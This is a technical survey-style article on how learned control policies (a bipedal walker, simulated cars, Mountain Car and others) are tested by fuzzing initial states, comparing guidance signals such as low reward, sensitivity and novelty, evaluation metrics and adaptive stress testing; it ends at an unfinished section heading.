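# Guidance Signals for Testing Learned Policies: State Coverage, Sensitivity to Initial States and Low Reward

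## Testing a learned policy by searching for initial states that make it fail

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. When the policy is a neural network trained to drive a simulated car or balance a robot, engineers cannot find its faults by reading its code. Instead, they run it from many initial states and look for those that lead to a collision or a fall. But a well-trained policy rarely fails, and each run takes simulator time, so most test generators choose the next test using a number computed from earlier ones.

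Such a number is a guidance signal. The main ones are low reward, sensitivity to small changes in the initial state, the novelty of the states a run visits, and a predicted probability of failure. Most tools combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell which signal is responsible for a tool's results.

### A two-legged robot as the running example

Much of this research uses a simulation of a two-legged robot that has to walk across uneven ground. The simulation is part of Gymnasium, a public library of training environments. Its documentation page, *Bipedal Walker*, lists the 24 numbers that make up the robot's state at each time step. They cover the speed and rotation of the body, the positions and speeds of the joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten distance readings from a laser rangefinder. The policy turns these numbers into an action, which is a motor speed for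 each of the two hips and two knees. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a reward. The robot gains points for walking forward, more than 300 in total by the far end, and loses a few for motor torque and 100 for falling. The run ends when the robot's body touches the ground or the robot passes the end of the terrain.

A complete run of this kind is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the cumulative reward. The mathematical name for the whole arrangement is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" stands for an assumption: once the current state is known, the earlier ones add nothing to a prediction of the next. For a fixed policy,

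$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \ldots, s_0) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t).$$

Testers hold the policy fixed and vary the initial state of the episode. The walker always starts upright at the left end with its knees slightly bent, so testers vary the ground ahead of it. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022), an early general-purpose tool for testing policies, describes a terrain as a sequence of ground types such as flat, stairs and stump. The initial state can therefore include the layout of the environment as well as the position of the thing that moves. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a parking task whose initial state is 24 numbers that give the target slot, the car's position and the slots already occupied by other cars.

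An initial state does not always determine the whole episode, because some simulators draw random numbers as they run. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore defines a test case as an initial state plus a key that determines all the randomness. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) note that the walking and driving simulations in the original MDPFuzz evaluation contain randomness, and that they know of no way to control it fully in the driving simulator. An initial state that led to a crash in that simulator may not lead to one again.

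### What counts as a failure

Testers use a pass-or-fail rule, called an oracle, to classify each finished episode. Under the usual rule for the walker, an episode fails if the walker falls within 300 steps. For a simulated car, an episode fails if the car collides, and under some rules also if it doesn't reach its destination in time.

Low reward alone is not a failure under these rules. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the tool CureFuzz, explicitly excludes episodes whose reward drops below a threshold without a catastrophe. A walker that shuffles slowly to step 300 therefore passes. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different criterion in its tool, Delta, which runs a second policy from the same initial state and fails the policy under test if the second one earns more reward.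 The shuffling walker could easily fail that test. The choice of criterion affects any claim about guidance, because a search that follows low reward has an advantage when the verdict also depends on reward.

A failure also has to be avoidable, because falling into a pit that no robot could cross is not evidence of a flaw in the policy. Pang and colleagues require that an optimal policy could get through every initial state they use. For the walker, they keep the first 20 frames flat and put a flat stretch between any two hurdles. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) check that a failure was avoidable by running a second, more robust policy on the same input, and count the failure only if the second policy succeeds. This rule is cautious, but it misses any weakness that the two policies share.

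### Why a strange action is not yet a failure

Before researchers turned to policies, much of the work on testing neural networks concerned image classifiers. Testers commonly checked for consistency, counting it as an error if a small, harmless change to an image altered the network's answer. A tester applying the same rule to driving would report a fault whenever the car steered differently from how it should.

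Pang and colleagues tested whether such deviations matter, using a driving policy that had won the camera-only track of a competition in CARLA, a driving simulator. They first changed a single steering command, two seconds into a drive, from almost straight (0.02) to a clear right turn (0.5). The car was back to normal within a few frames. They then ran the policy 1,000 times from random initial states, for 100 frames each, and forced the steering fully left or fully right in randomly chosen frames. No run ended in a collision when they forced 1% of frames, which is one frame per run. The share of runs that ended in a collision was 1.5% with 5% of frames forced, 2.3% with 10%, 6.0% with 25% and 11.5% with 50%.

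So a policy can act wrongly many times and still recover, and a rule that counted each wrong action would mostly report harmless events. But scattered errors leave the policy time to correct itself, and they push the car left about as often as right. Ten bad frames in a row might well do more damage than ten spread over the run, and the experiment did not separate those cases.

Forcing a quarter of the steering commands produced crashes at a higher rate than changing the initial states did. When Pang and colleagues ran their own tool on the same driving policy, changing only initial states, they got about 162 collisions from some 3,480 mutated starts, or 4.7%. But the tester caused the crashes under forced steering, while the policy itself chose every action in the episodes with changed starts.

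### Why testers change only the start

The same reasoning applies to changing the surroundings halfway through an episode. If a tester moved another car into the road at frame 50, the policy might well hit it, but the car would have appeared from nowhere, and the frames before and after the change would not fit together. Pang and colleagues concede that changing arbitrary frames would test more of the policy and might reveal more defects. They decide against it because defects found that way may not correspond to anything that could happen on a road. If the tester changes only the initial state, the simulator computes everything that follows, so the episode stays coherent.

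Because the tester controls only the initial state, reaching a dangerous situation at step 200 requires finding a start from which the policy's own 200 decisions lead there. The tester usually has no formula for how the simulator moves from state to state, so there is no gradient to follow from the crash back to the start. The search therefore relies on trial and error, and the tester has to decide how to choose which initial states to try.

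### Random testing and the fuzzing loop

The simplest method is random testing, which involves drawing initial states independently, running the policy from each one and recording the failures. The walker policy that Kang and colleagues tested fell on 1.6% of random terrains, so finding a failure would take about 62 runs on average. Runs that pass have no influence on the next draw. But random testing needs no calculation to choose initial states, and because the draws are independent, the share of runs that fail also estimates how often the policy fails. Guided search doesn't provide that estimate, because it deliberately tests some initial states more than others.

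Most of the guided methods are forms of fuzzing. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define the term broadly, as running a program over and over with generated inputs that may be malformed. The version that policy testers use makes new inputs by slightly altering old ones. With the walker as the subject, it goes like this:

1. Sample a set of random terrains, run the policy on each, and store them in a seed pool together with their rewards and any other measurements.
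2. Pick one terrain, the seed, from the pool.
3. Mutate it slightly, for instance by turning a flat stretch into stairs, and check that the result is still a valid terrain.
4. Run the policy on the mutated terrain.
5. If the robot falls, record the terrain as a failure.
6. If it does not fall, either keep the terrain in the pool or discard it, then go back to step 2.

Pang and colleagues sampled for two hours and then ran the loop for twelve. They recorded any terrain that made the robot fall as a failure and did not return it to the pool. The rule for keeping a mutant therefore applies only to episodes that the policy survived, and it relies on an estimate of which is closest to a failure or to something new.

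A single simulator run can last tens of seconds, according to Xu and colleagues, so time limits how much a tester can search. In the CARLA test of Pang and colleagues, the driving policy and the simulator used 11.45 of the 12 hours, leaving a small share for calculating the signals. For the walker, those calculations took 3.79 hours, almost a third of the total. A random tester could have used that time for more runs, so a signal helps only if it finds more failures than the extra runs would have.

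### Three places where a signal can act

First, a signal can influence which seed the fuzzer picks. MDPFuzz gives each seed a number called its energy and picks seeds in proportion to it. If three terrains have energies of 1, 1 and 2, the fuzzer picks the last one half the time. The energy measures sensitivity, which is roughly how much the reward changes when the initial state changes slightly. CureFuzz picks seeds the same way but weights each one by the sum of three terms: low reward, the novelty of the states in the episode, and how far apart two episodes end when they start from nearly the same state.

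A fuzzer can also use a signal to decide which mutants stay in the pool. MDPFuzz keeps a mutant if its episode earned less reward than its parent's, or if its sequence of states is unlike those already seen. CureFuzz, by He and colleagues, uses much the same rule with a different measure of novelty. CureFuzz therefore uses low reward both to pick seeds and to keep mutants, and an experiment that removed it from only one of these steps would understate how much low reward contributes.

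Both of these decisions need a finished episode, but a tester can also decide whether to run a test at all. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on records from a policy's training and used it to choose which starts to test. INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, builds on this idea by using a failure predictor to guide a search. As *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) explains, the predictor estimates the probability of failure from any starting condition without a simulation, and the search alters starting conditions to raise that probability. Only those with the highest predicted probabilities are simulated. DreamTest uses a learned model to predict the whole episode before giving a score. SeqDivFuzz, one of the tools that Kang and colleagues compared, starts every run but stops it early if the states are too similar to earlier ones.

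Skipping runs saves the most time, but testers will miss any failure that the predictor wrongly rules out. Pang and colleagues object that a predictor built on the training history is poorly suited to finding new kinds of crash. Such a predictor also needs that history, which someone testing a purchased policy may not have. MDPFuzz needs less information, since it treats the policy as a black box and observes only the states and the cumulative reward.

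MDPFuzz picks seeds by sensitivity and keeps mutants that yield low reward or are novel. If it finds many failures, any of these three signals could be responsible, and so could simply mutating old inputs. The original evaluation compared the full tool with a version that lacked the novelty signal, but not with random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb added that baseline two years later.

### The descent from software fuzzing

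Policy testers took this loop almost unchanged from ordinary software testing. Miller and colleagues wrote the first fuzzer in the early 1990s, a tool that fed random input to UNIX programs. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, by Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, describes the loop as it stood by 2016 in AFL, a very successful fuzzer: choose a seed, decide how many mutants to make from it, run them, record the crashes, and keep any other mutant that is "interesting".

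AFL treats an input as interesting if it adds new coverage. The fuzzer inserts a few instructions at each branch of the program to count how often the program jumps from one block of code to the next, and it keeps an input that causes a new jump or a markedly different count. A seed's energy is the number of mutants it receives. Böhme and colleagues gave more energy to seeds that take rarely used paths through the program, and their version found at least ten times as many unique crashes as AFL.

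In Pang and colleagues' own analogy, novelty of the state sequence replaces code coverage, and sensitivity replaces seed energy. The analogy holds for where each signal is used in the loop, but it is weaker as an explanation of why the signal should work. A test can reveal a bug in a line of code only if it runs that line, so finding bugs in lines that no test has run requires new coverage. There is no comparable link between new states and failures. A walker can cross a landscape unlike any earlier one without stumbling, or fall on one that closely resembles the last.

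Böhme and colleagues point out that even the most effective software fuzzing technique performs worse than blind fuzzing if it takes too long to produce each test. The same lesson applies unchanged to testing learned policies.

The table below gives each family of signals its place in the loop, along with the information it needs.

| Signal | Where it acts | Information it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
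| None (random testing) | Nowhere | A way to draw valid initial states |
| Low reward | Keeping mutants; in CureFuzz also picking seeds | Cumulative reward of the mutant and of its parent |
| Sensitivity | Picking seeds | Cumulative rewards of two episodes from nearly identical starts, which means an extra run |
| State-sequence density | Keeping mutants | All the states of each episode, and a running statistical model of earlier ones |
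| Other measures of novelty | Picking seeds, keeping mutants, or ending a run early | The states of each episode, and a model or archive to compare them with |
| Predicted probability of failure | Deciding whether to run a test | Earlier episodes with known outcomes, usually from the policy's training |

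## How one guidance signal is judged better than another

Testers compare two guidance signals by running a search with each and measuring the result, but they use different measures, and the choice of measure can reverse the order of two methods. Pang and colleagues counted the failures that a method finds in twelve hours. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) counted the tests a method needs to find its first failure.

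### A constructed example

Suppose a policy fails on 0.2% of initial states, and these states form five separate groups of equal size, each with its own cause of failure. Random testing needs 1/0.002 = 500 tests on average to find a failure, so it finds about 20 in 10,000 tests. A guided method needs 2,000 tests to find its first failure. It then mutates states close to the one that failed, and 5% of the mutants fail. Its remaining 8,000 tests therefore produce 400 failures, all from one group.

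| Measure | Random testing | Guided method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests to the first failure | about 500 | 2,000 |
| Failures in 1,000 tests | about 2 | 0 |
| Failures in 10,000 tests | about 20 | 400 |
| Failures per test, over 10,000 tests | 0.2% | 4% |
| Groups found in 10,000 tests | almost always 5 | 1 |

The guided method overtakes random testing at about test 2,080, so even a simple count of failures ranks random testing higher with a budget of 2,000 tests and the guided method higher with 3,000.

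Someone deciding whether to release the policy mainly needs to know if it fails at all, and would prefer random testing here. An engineer who wants to repair the policy needs examples from all five groups, and 400 near-copies of one failure help little more than a handful would. But the copies are useful to an engineer studying that one weakness, because they show how far the failing region extends. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives three reasons for wanting varied failures: they help to improve the policy, they show the range of its wrong decisions, and their variety can be used to measure test coverage.

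In real comparisons, too, which method ranks higher can depend on the measure. In the parking task of *The Pursuit of Diversity*, INDAGO found a median of 14.5 failures per run, while INDAGO-Nexus, a version whose search also rewards variety, found 10. But the failures INDAGO-Nexus found covered seven kinds of behaviour, compared with five for INDAGO.

Kang and colleagues also measure how early a method finds failures, using the area under the curve of cumulative failures against time. In the constructed example, with the number of tests used in place of time, the area is about 100,000 for random testing and 1.6 million for the guided method. The guided method's slow start only reduces its lead from 20-fold to 16-fold, so this area can't replace a measure of how long a method takes to find its first failure.

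### Failures per hour and failures per test

The number of failures $N$ that a method finds in a fixed time $T$ is the number of tests it runs multiplied by the share $p$ of them that fail:

$$N = \frac{T}{c_{\text{run}} + c_{\text{choose}}} \times p$$

Here $c_{\text{run}}$ is the average time to run an episode and $c_{\text{choose}}$ is the average time to choose a test and calculate the signal. Throughput is one divided by their sum. Only $p$ reflects how well the signal guides the search, so a method whose signal is quick to calculate can be judged better on throughput alone.

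In Kang and colleagues' results for the two-legged walker, QDFuzz, a tool that searches for failures with differing behaviour, ran 131,919 tests in twelve hours, and 5.56% of them produced failures. Random testing ran 444,764 tests, and 1.81% of them did. QDFuzz therefore found about three times as many failures per test, but random testing found more in total, 8,026 against 7,330.

If choosing tests at random takes almost no time, a signal finds more failures than random testing in the same total time only if it raises $p$, the failures per test, by more than the factor $1 + c_{\text{choose}}/c_{\text{run}}$. In the walker test of Pang and colleagues, where the guidance calculations took almost a third of the time, the signal had to raise failures per test by about 46% to match random testing. For CARLA, where episodes are slow to run, the same calculation gives about 5%. Random tests can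 sometimes take longer to choose, though. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, Mazouni and Gotlieb found that drawing a random start took longer than mutating an old one.

When the testing time is fixed, the result also depends on the computer and the quality of the code. A faster routine for calculating a signal would raise a method's score without making its guidance better. For the self-driving task in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, a few configurations ran on a different computer and finished considerably faster, which makes the times to first failure hard to compare.

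Mazouni and Gotlieb avoided this in their replication by giving every method 5,000 tests and reporting running time separately. With the number of tests fixed, only $p$ can differ. But the tester has to decide what counts as a test. Mazouni and Gotlieb's count included the tests the fuzzers ran while filling their seed pools. Xu and colleagues allowed each method 50 simulator runs and did not count predictions, though some searches can make up to 5,000 of them for each start they propose.

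These choices can change which method looks better. On Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, Lin and colleagues report that MDPFuzz needed 96 tests on average to find a failure, while their own method of evenly spread tests needed 444. MDPFuzz still took longer, 4.7 seconds against 2.2. The 96 tests also exclude 2,000 passing episodes that MDPFuzz was given beforehand for its seed pool. Including them would have brought its total to about 2,100 tests, close to the 2,177 that random testing needed.

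Kang and colleagues also report the average number of mutation generations per failure, which doesn't depend on hardware. This differs from the number of tests per failure. On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed about one generation per failure, although only 1.3% of its tests failed. The measure evidently counts the mutations between a seed and its failing descendant and leaves out the mutants that passed.

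### Whether the initial state is solvable

Testers check that an initial state is solvable, meaning that some sequence of actions would pass the test. If failures from unsolvable states counted, the best-scoring method would be one that produces such states.

The simplest check is a set of rules for building the environment, such as Pang and colleagues' requirement of flat stretches between hurdles. Such rules exclude only the problems that their author foresaw. Kang and colleagues describe each start in CARLA with 66 numbers, and a start's validity depends on so many unstated constraints that they consider it impractical to check every start individually.

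Lin and colleagues instead choose a range for each number in the initial state and confirm that the hardest starts within those ranges are solvable. This relies on knowing which starts are hardest, and it excludes solvable starts outside the ranges. They also publish a strong policy for each of their three simpler tasks to confirm that every failure there was avoidable. They have no such policy for their fourth task, a humanoid robot whose initial state has 47 numbers.

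Checking failures with a second policy doesn't require knowing which starts are hard. The second policies that Kang and colleagues use failed on 0% of random starts in the two simpler tasks and on 2.5% in CARLA, where the policy under test failed on 7.2%. But guided methods look for difficult starts, on which the second policy probably fails more than 2.5% of the time. The check may therefore discard more genuine failures from a method that searches the hardest regions, which would distort the comparison. Delta, the tool of He and colleagues, trains its second policy only on recorded runs of the policy under test, which makes shared weaknesses even more likely.

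In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues compare a policy's runs on two versions of a state, one of which is easier in the sense that any solution to the harder version also works for it. For example, removing a parked car makes a road easier. If the policy gets through with the parked car there but crashes without it, its successful run proves that the crash was avoidable, so no second policy is needed. The method misses every failure where the policy fails on both versions.

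In planning problems, where the tester has a formal model of every action and its possible outcomes, an exact answer is possible. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, set $V^{\pi}(s) = 1$ if policy $\pi$ can reach an unsafe state from $s$ under some possible outcome, and 0 if it can't. $V^{*}(s)$ is the lowest value that any policy achieves. A state is a bug if

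$$V^{\pi}(s) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad V^{*}(s) = 0.$$

A state is a bug if the policy accelerates towards a wall it could have avoided, but not if another object might hit the car whatever the policy does, in which case $V^{*}(s) = 1$.

Finding $V^{*}$ can take a long search, so Jain and colleagues also try a narrower one, limited to policies that differ from the tested one in at most $r$ decisions on any run. If they find a safe policy, the failure was avoidable, and with $r = 1$ a single changed decision would have prevented it. If they find none, the failure may still have been avoidable. The exact definition also considers only the worst case. If even the best policy has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing from some state, that state counts as unsafe, so a policy that crashes from it half the time is not counted as having a bug there. A simulator such as CARLA also lacks the kind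 of model that this analysis needs.

### What counts as a different failure

Many papers report "unique" failures but define the word very differently. Kang and colleagues treat two failures as distinct if either the initial state or the path that follows differs. They point out that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions for different reasons, such as misjudging the distance in one case and reacting late in the other. But when the initial state consists of continuous numbers, almost every failure is unique under this rule, including all 400 near-copies in the constructed example.

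Some searches start from failures recorded during the policy's training and can score well by reproducing them. To exclude exact replays, Xu and colleagues count a failure as novel only if its initial state differs from every recorded failing state after rounding to four decimal places. However, a change of 0.001 in one number is still enough to make a failure novel. They also found that many of the records were out of date because the policy had since changed. When they re-ran the initial states from the parking task with the final policy, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

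A grid groups failures that start close together. He and colleagues divide each dimension of the initial state into intervals and count the cells that contain at least one bug. For Delta, a bug is an episode where the second policy earned more reward. On Mountain Car, with 100 intervals per dimension, 3,752 bugs fell into about 58 cells. The grid works poorly when the initial state has many dimensions, because even five intervals in each of ten dimensions make almost ten million cells. On Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, 1,543 bugs fell into 1,508 cells, so the grid grouped hardly any of them.

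Jain and colleagues define a fault as a single decision that takes the policy from a state where safety was still possible to one where it might not be. This identifies the mistake itself, which none of the earlier definitions does. In their driving example, the policy accelerates towards a wall, and every earlier state on that run also counts as a bug, including one 27 steps before, when the car turned a corner. Counting bug states would therefore give dozens of problems when the policy made only one wrong decision. But finding faults requires the exact analysis, so testers who work with simulators group failures by how they look instead.

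### Measuring variety

*The Pursuit of Diversity* groups failures by behaviour. It records a path for each failing episode, such as the car's position at every step, and pads the shorter paths with zeros so that all have the same length. Principal component analysis then reduces each path to a few numbers, and k-means clustering groups similar paths. The number of groups with at least one failure is the number of unique failures, and an entropy score measures how evenly the failures are spread among the groups. The same procedure applied to the initial states gives input diversity.

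Grouping failures by input and grouping them by behaviour can rank tools differently. On the walker, Kang and colleagues found that SeqDivFuzz's failures fell into 8 groups by input and 2 by behaviour, while QDFuzz's fell into 2 by input and about 16 by behaviour.

The result also depends on the number of groups chosen for k-means. *The Pursuit of Diversity* adds a group only if doing so improves the silhouette score, a measure of how well separated the groups are, by at least 20%. But the score is undefined for a single group, so this procedure cannot easily identify failures that are all alike. Kang and colleagues use the same rule, and 20 of their 36 average diversity scores are exactly 2.0. Some of those scores may well come from one kind of failure split in two. Xu and colleagues instead repeat the count for every number of groups from 2 to 40, using the same groups for all methods,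 so that the result does not depend on one chosen number.

There is some evidence that the groups reflect real differences. Kang and colleagues examined four failed walks and found that the two from one group were forward falls and the two from another were backward falls. Four examples are too few to tell how often this holds.

Lin and colleagues measure how widely the tests themselves are spread, using nearest-neighbour entropy:

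$$H = C + \frac{d}{n}\left(\log r_1 + \log r_2 + \dots + \log r_n\right)$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of tests, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $r_i$ is the distance from the $i$-th test to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 10$ in most of their work. $C$ is a constant for a given task, number of tests and choice of $k$. Tests that are close together have small distances and a low score. If all distances halve, the score falls by $d \log 2$, which is 1.4 in two dimensions and 32.6 in 47, so scores are comparable only within one task. The measure includes all tests, whether they pass or fail, so a method that spread 10,000 tests evenly would score very well even if it found no failures.

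### Random environments and few repetitions

In a simulator that uses random numbers, a failure may not recur, or it may recur along a different path, which would count as a second unique failure under Kang and colleagues' definition. Eniser and colleagues therefore run each pair of states several times and report a bug only if the policy does worse on the easier state in every pair of runs.

Lin and colleagues fix the simulator's random numbers instead, as do Mazouni and Gotlieb in their replication. This makes failures repeatable but narrows the test. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's tests on Lunar Lander, where a craft has to land on uneven ground, fixing the random numbers also fixed the landscape, so only the initial push on the craft could vary.

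The search is also random, and the number of tests needed to find the first failure is especially noisy. When random testing needs 500 tests on average, the standard deviation is also about 500, so an average over five repetitions has a standard error of roughly 220. Even 20 repetitions leave a lot of noise. On the humanoid, Lin and colleagues found 112 failures in 100,000 random tests, which implies an average of about 890 tests to the first failure, but their average over 20 repetitions was 1,261, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

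Failure counts can be just as unstable. Kang and colleagues report that, over five runs in CARLA, MDPFuzz found an average of 291 failures and QDFuzz 195, with standard deviations of 55% and 68% of those averages. The difference of 96 is about as large as its own standard error. They use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences could be due to chance. With only five pairs, its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0625, so no difference on a single task could reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

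## Low reward as a guide to failure

Training a policy by reinforcement learning requires a reward function, so testers can often score every episode without extra work. Pang and colleagues use this score in MDPFuzz because they treat a low cumulative reward as a sign of a high risk of catastrophic failure. A driving policy, for example, gains points for following its route and loses them for collisions, running red lights and speeding.

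Let $r$ be the cumulative reward from a seed and $r'$ the cumulative reward from a mutant of that seed. If the mutant's episode passes, the low-reward rule keeps the mutant in the pool when

$$r' < r$$

and discards it otherwise. The rule compares the mutant only with its parent, whatever the rest of the pool has earned. It also ignores the size of the difference, so a drop of 0.1 points counts as much as a drop of 100.

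### Six tests on a constructed task

Suppose a robot has to climb a single step between 0 and 20 cm high. A better policy could climb any step in this range, but the policy under test falls if the step is higher than 19 cm. Climbing a step of height $x$ cm earns $300 - 10x$ points, because higher steps take more motor effort, and a fall earns −100. The pool starts with steps of 6 and 11 cm, and each mutation changes the height by at most 3 cm.

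| Test | Seed (reward) | Mutant (reward) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 cm (190) | 13 cm (170) | Keep |
| 2 | 13 cm (170) | 12 cm (180) | Discard |
| 3 | 6 cm (240) | 7 cm (230) | Keep |
| 4 | 13 cm (170) | 16 cm (140) | Keep |
| 5 | 16 cm (140) | 18 cm (120) | Keep |
| 6 | 18 cm (120) | 19.4 cm (−100) | Record as a failure |

No single mutation of the two original seeds could have made the robot fall, since the highest step within reach was 14 cm. The search found a fall by storing intermediate steps of 13, 16 and 18 cm. These mutations are hand-picked, and about half of random ones would lower the step.

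The third test shows a weakness of the rule. The rule keeps the 7 cm step because its reward of 230 is less than 240, although the pool already contains a seed that earned 170. The rule controls which mutants enter the pool but not how the search divides its tests among them.

### Reward as the fitness of a search

Some searches use reward more heavily, as a fitness score that ranks all candidates. Hill climbing keeps one current initial state, tries several mutants of it, and moves to the one with the lowest reward. It stops when no mutant has a lower reward than the current state. In the example, it would start from 11 cm and never use any tests on the 6 cm step. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of initial states and favors those with low reward as parents. It combines pairs of parents, for instance by joining the first half of one terrain to the second half of another. It then mutates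 the results and drops the members with the highest reward.

Both methods concentrate their tests where reward is lowest, so they gain more than the low-reward rule when low reward guides tests towards failures, and lose more when it doesn't.

### Four premises behind the signal

The case for following low reward depends on four claims about the task:

1. Failures earn low reward.
2. Passing episodes close to a failure earn less than passing episodes far from one.
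3. A chain of small mutations, each with a lower reward than the last, leads from the pool to a failure.
4. Low reward is not common for harmless reasons.

Using low reward as a guide to failure assumes that failures earn less than passes. This is always true in some benchmark tasks. In Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward is the number of steps survived, up to 500 for a pass, so every failure earns less than every pass. Other reward schemes can break the assumption. If a delivery robot earns 10 points per metre and loses 50 for a collision, a fast run that crashes after 90 metres earns 850 points, while a cautious run that covers 60 metres safely earns 600. Pang and colleagues accept this limit, saying that testers can add other kinds of failure to MDPFuzz as long as those failures lead to reasonably low rewards.

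The low-reward rule depends less on this premise than a genetic algorithm that ranks failing and passing runs together does. The rule applies only to passing episodes, so the fuzzer would record the 850-point crash regardless of its reward. The genetic algorithm would tend to drop the crash from its population.

**Near misses must earn less than safe passes.** If the climbing robot earned 300 points for any successful climb, the rule would discard the 13, 16 and 18 cm steps, and the search would never move beyond its starting seeds. The penalty for falling wouldn't help, because it applies only after a fall. Cart Pole has this problem, since every passing episode earns exactly 500. Lin and colleagues object more broadly that a well-trained policy earns consistently high rewards, which give the search little guidance.

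Reward can even rise near a failure. A racing policy rewarded for speed may earn the most when it cuts a corner a few centimetres from the barrier. Searching for low reward would then favour starts from which the car takes the corner slowly and wide.

**A chain of falling rewards reaches the failure.** Suppose the robot steps onto anything up to 12 cm and jumps onto anything higher, which takes less effort. The reward is $300 - 10x$ up to 12 cm and $340 - 10x$ above it. A 12 cm step earns 180 points. Its mutants reach at most 15 cm, which earns 190, and every lower step also earns more than 180, so the rule discards them all. Reward falls steadily from just above 12 cm to the point where the robot falls, but a search that starts at 12 cm or lower can't get past 12 cm. It would need larger mutations, a seed above 12 cm, or a second signal that keeps some mutants despite their higher reward.

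Pang and colleagues saw something similar in an aircraft collision-avoidance task whose initial state has only five numbers. Without its density signal, MDPFuzz performed about as well as the full version for four hours. The reduced version then found hardly any new crashes and soon stopped because it ran out of seeds, while the full version found 37 more crashes over the next eight hours. Dead ends like the 12 cm step might explain this, but the published algorithm never removes seeds from the pool, so it is unclear how the pool ran out.

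Whether a low reward means that a policy is close to failure depends on the pass-or-fail rule. Suppose a warehouse robot loses one point per second until it reaches its goal, and fails only if it collides with something. Moving its start a metre further away lowers its reward without making a collision any more likely, so a search for low rewards could lead to the far corner of an empty warehouse. In Lin and colleagues' version of Mountain Car, the car loses one point per step and fails if it takes more than 200 steps, so a slow pass is close to a failure.

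Chance can also lower the reward. If the simulator uses random numbers, a mutant that is no more dangerous than its parent will earn a lower reward about half the time. The rule keeps these mutants, so the pool fills up with seeds that earned less only by chance.

### Severity measures written by the tester

The reward function is for training the policy on its task, which includes speed, comfort and saving energy. A tester can instead define a separate severity measure based only on how close an episode came to failing. For a car, this is usually the smallest distance to any obstacle during the episode.

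Suppose a car earns 100 points for arriving and loses one per second. One drive takes 40 seconds and passes a parked van with 0.2 metres to spare, while another takes 45 seconds and never comes within 3 metres of anything. The rewards are 60 and 55, so a search guided by low reward would favour the safe drive, whereas one guided by the smallest distance would favour the near miss. Using the smallest distance also avoids summing over the whole drive, where hundreds of ordinary steps can mask one dangerous moment.

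A severity measure of this kind makes the first two premises true almost by definition, and slowness no longer causes low scores. But it doesn't guarantee that a series of small mutations can reach a failure. It also requires information that a tester may not have. For example, a driving policy may receive only camera images, so the distances have to come from the simulator. And each kind of failure needs its own measure, since distance to obstacles doesn't measure how close a robot is to falling over.

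Even distance can mislead. A car driving slowly down a narrow street stays close to the walls without being in much danger. Time to collision handles that case better because it also accounts for speed.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The method, developed for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, combines a severity measure with the probability of the events that lead to the failure. A second learned agent acts as an adversary and chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind, sensor noise or a move by another vehicle, at every time step. The tester supplies a model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of how probable each disturbance is in the current state.

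Unlike methods that change only the initial state, this one can introduce disturbances throughout the episode. The simulator computes the consequences of each disturbance, which keeps the episode coherent, but the episode is only as realistic as the probability model. If the tester allows only one disturbance, before the first step, the method becomes a search for the most likely initial state that leads to failure.

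The adversary earns its own reward, which is separate from that of the policy under test:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus of zero or more, and $d$ is the miss distance, the tester's measure of how close the episode came to failing. The logarithms sum to the log probability of the whole sequence, so among failures, the most likely one earns the adversary the highest reward. Lee and colleagues include probability because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and finding this teaches the tester little.

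The terms have to be on suitable scales. Suppose $R_E = 0$ and the adversary has found a failure with a log-probability of −12 and a near miss with a log-probability of −5 and a miss distance of 2. The failure scores −12 and the near miss −7, so the adversary selects the near miss. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) prevents this by subtracting a large constant from the score of every episode that ends without a failure. For a cart-pole task, the constant is 10,000 and the distance to failure is multiplied by 1,000. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, both numbers are ten times larger.

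The crossing example uses the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the episode, so a car that narrowly misses someone and drives on would appear safe. Using the smallest distance over the whole episode avoids this.

Lee and colleagues expect a good miss distance to speed up the search greatly, but they don't require one, since a large constant can take its place. Without a miss distance, all passing episodes look equally far from failure, as in Cart Pole.

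Adaptive stress testing also makes a chain of small mutations less necessary. The adversary can learn which disturbances work in which states, so it can build a failure step by step instead of finding one by chance through slight changes to the start. In Lee and colleagues' aircraft simulator, the state is hidden and the adversary can only choose a seed for the random-number generator at each step. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so small mutations are meaningless. A tree search instead extends the opening sequences of seeds that gave high totals. The adversary can still converge to a local optimum, which Koren and colleagues list among the method's limits.

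### A commercial truck as a recent test

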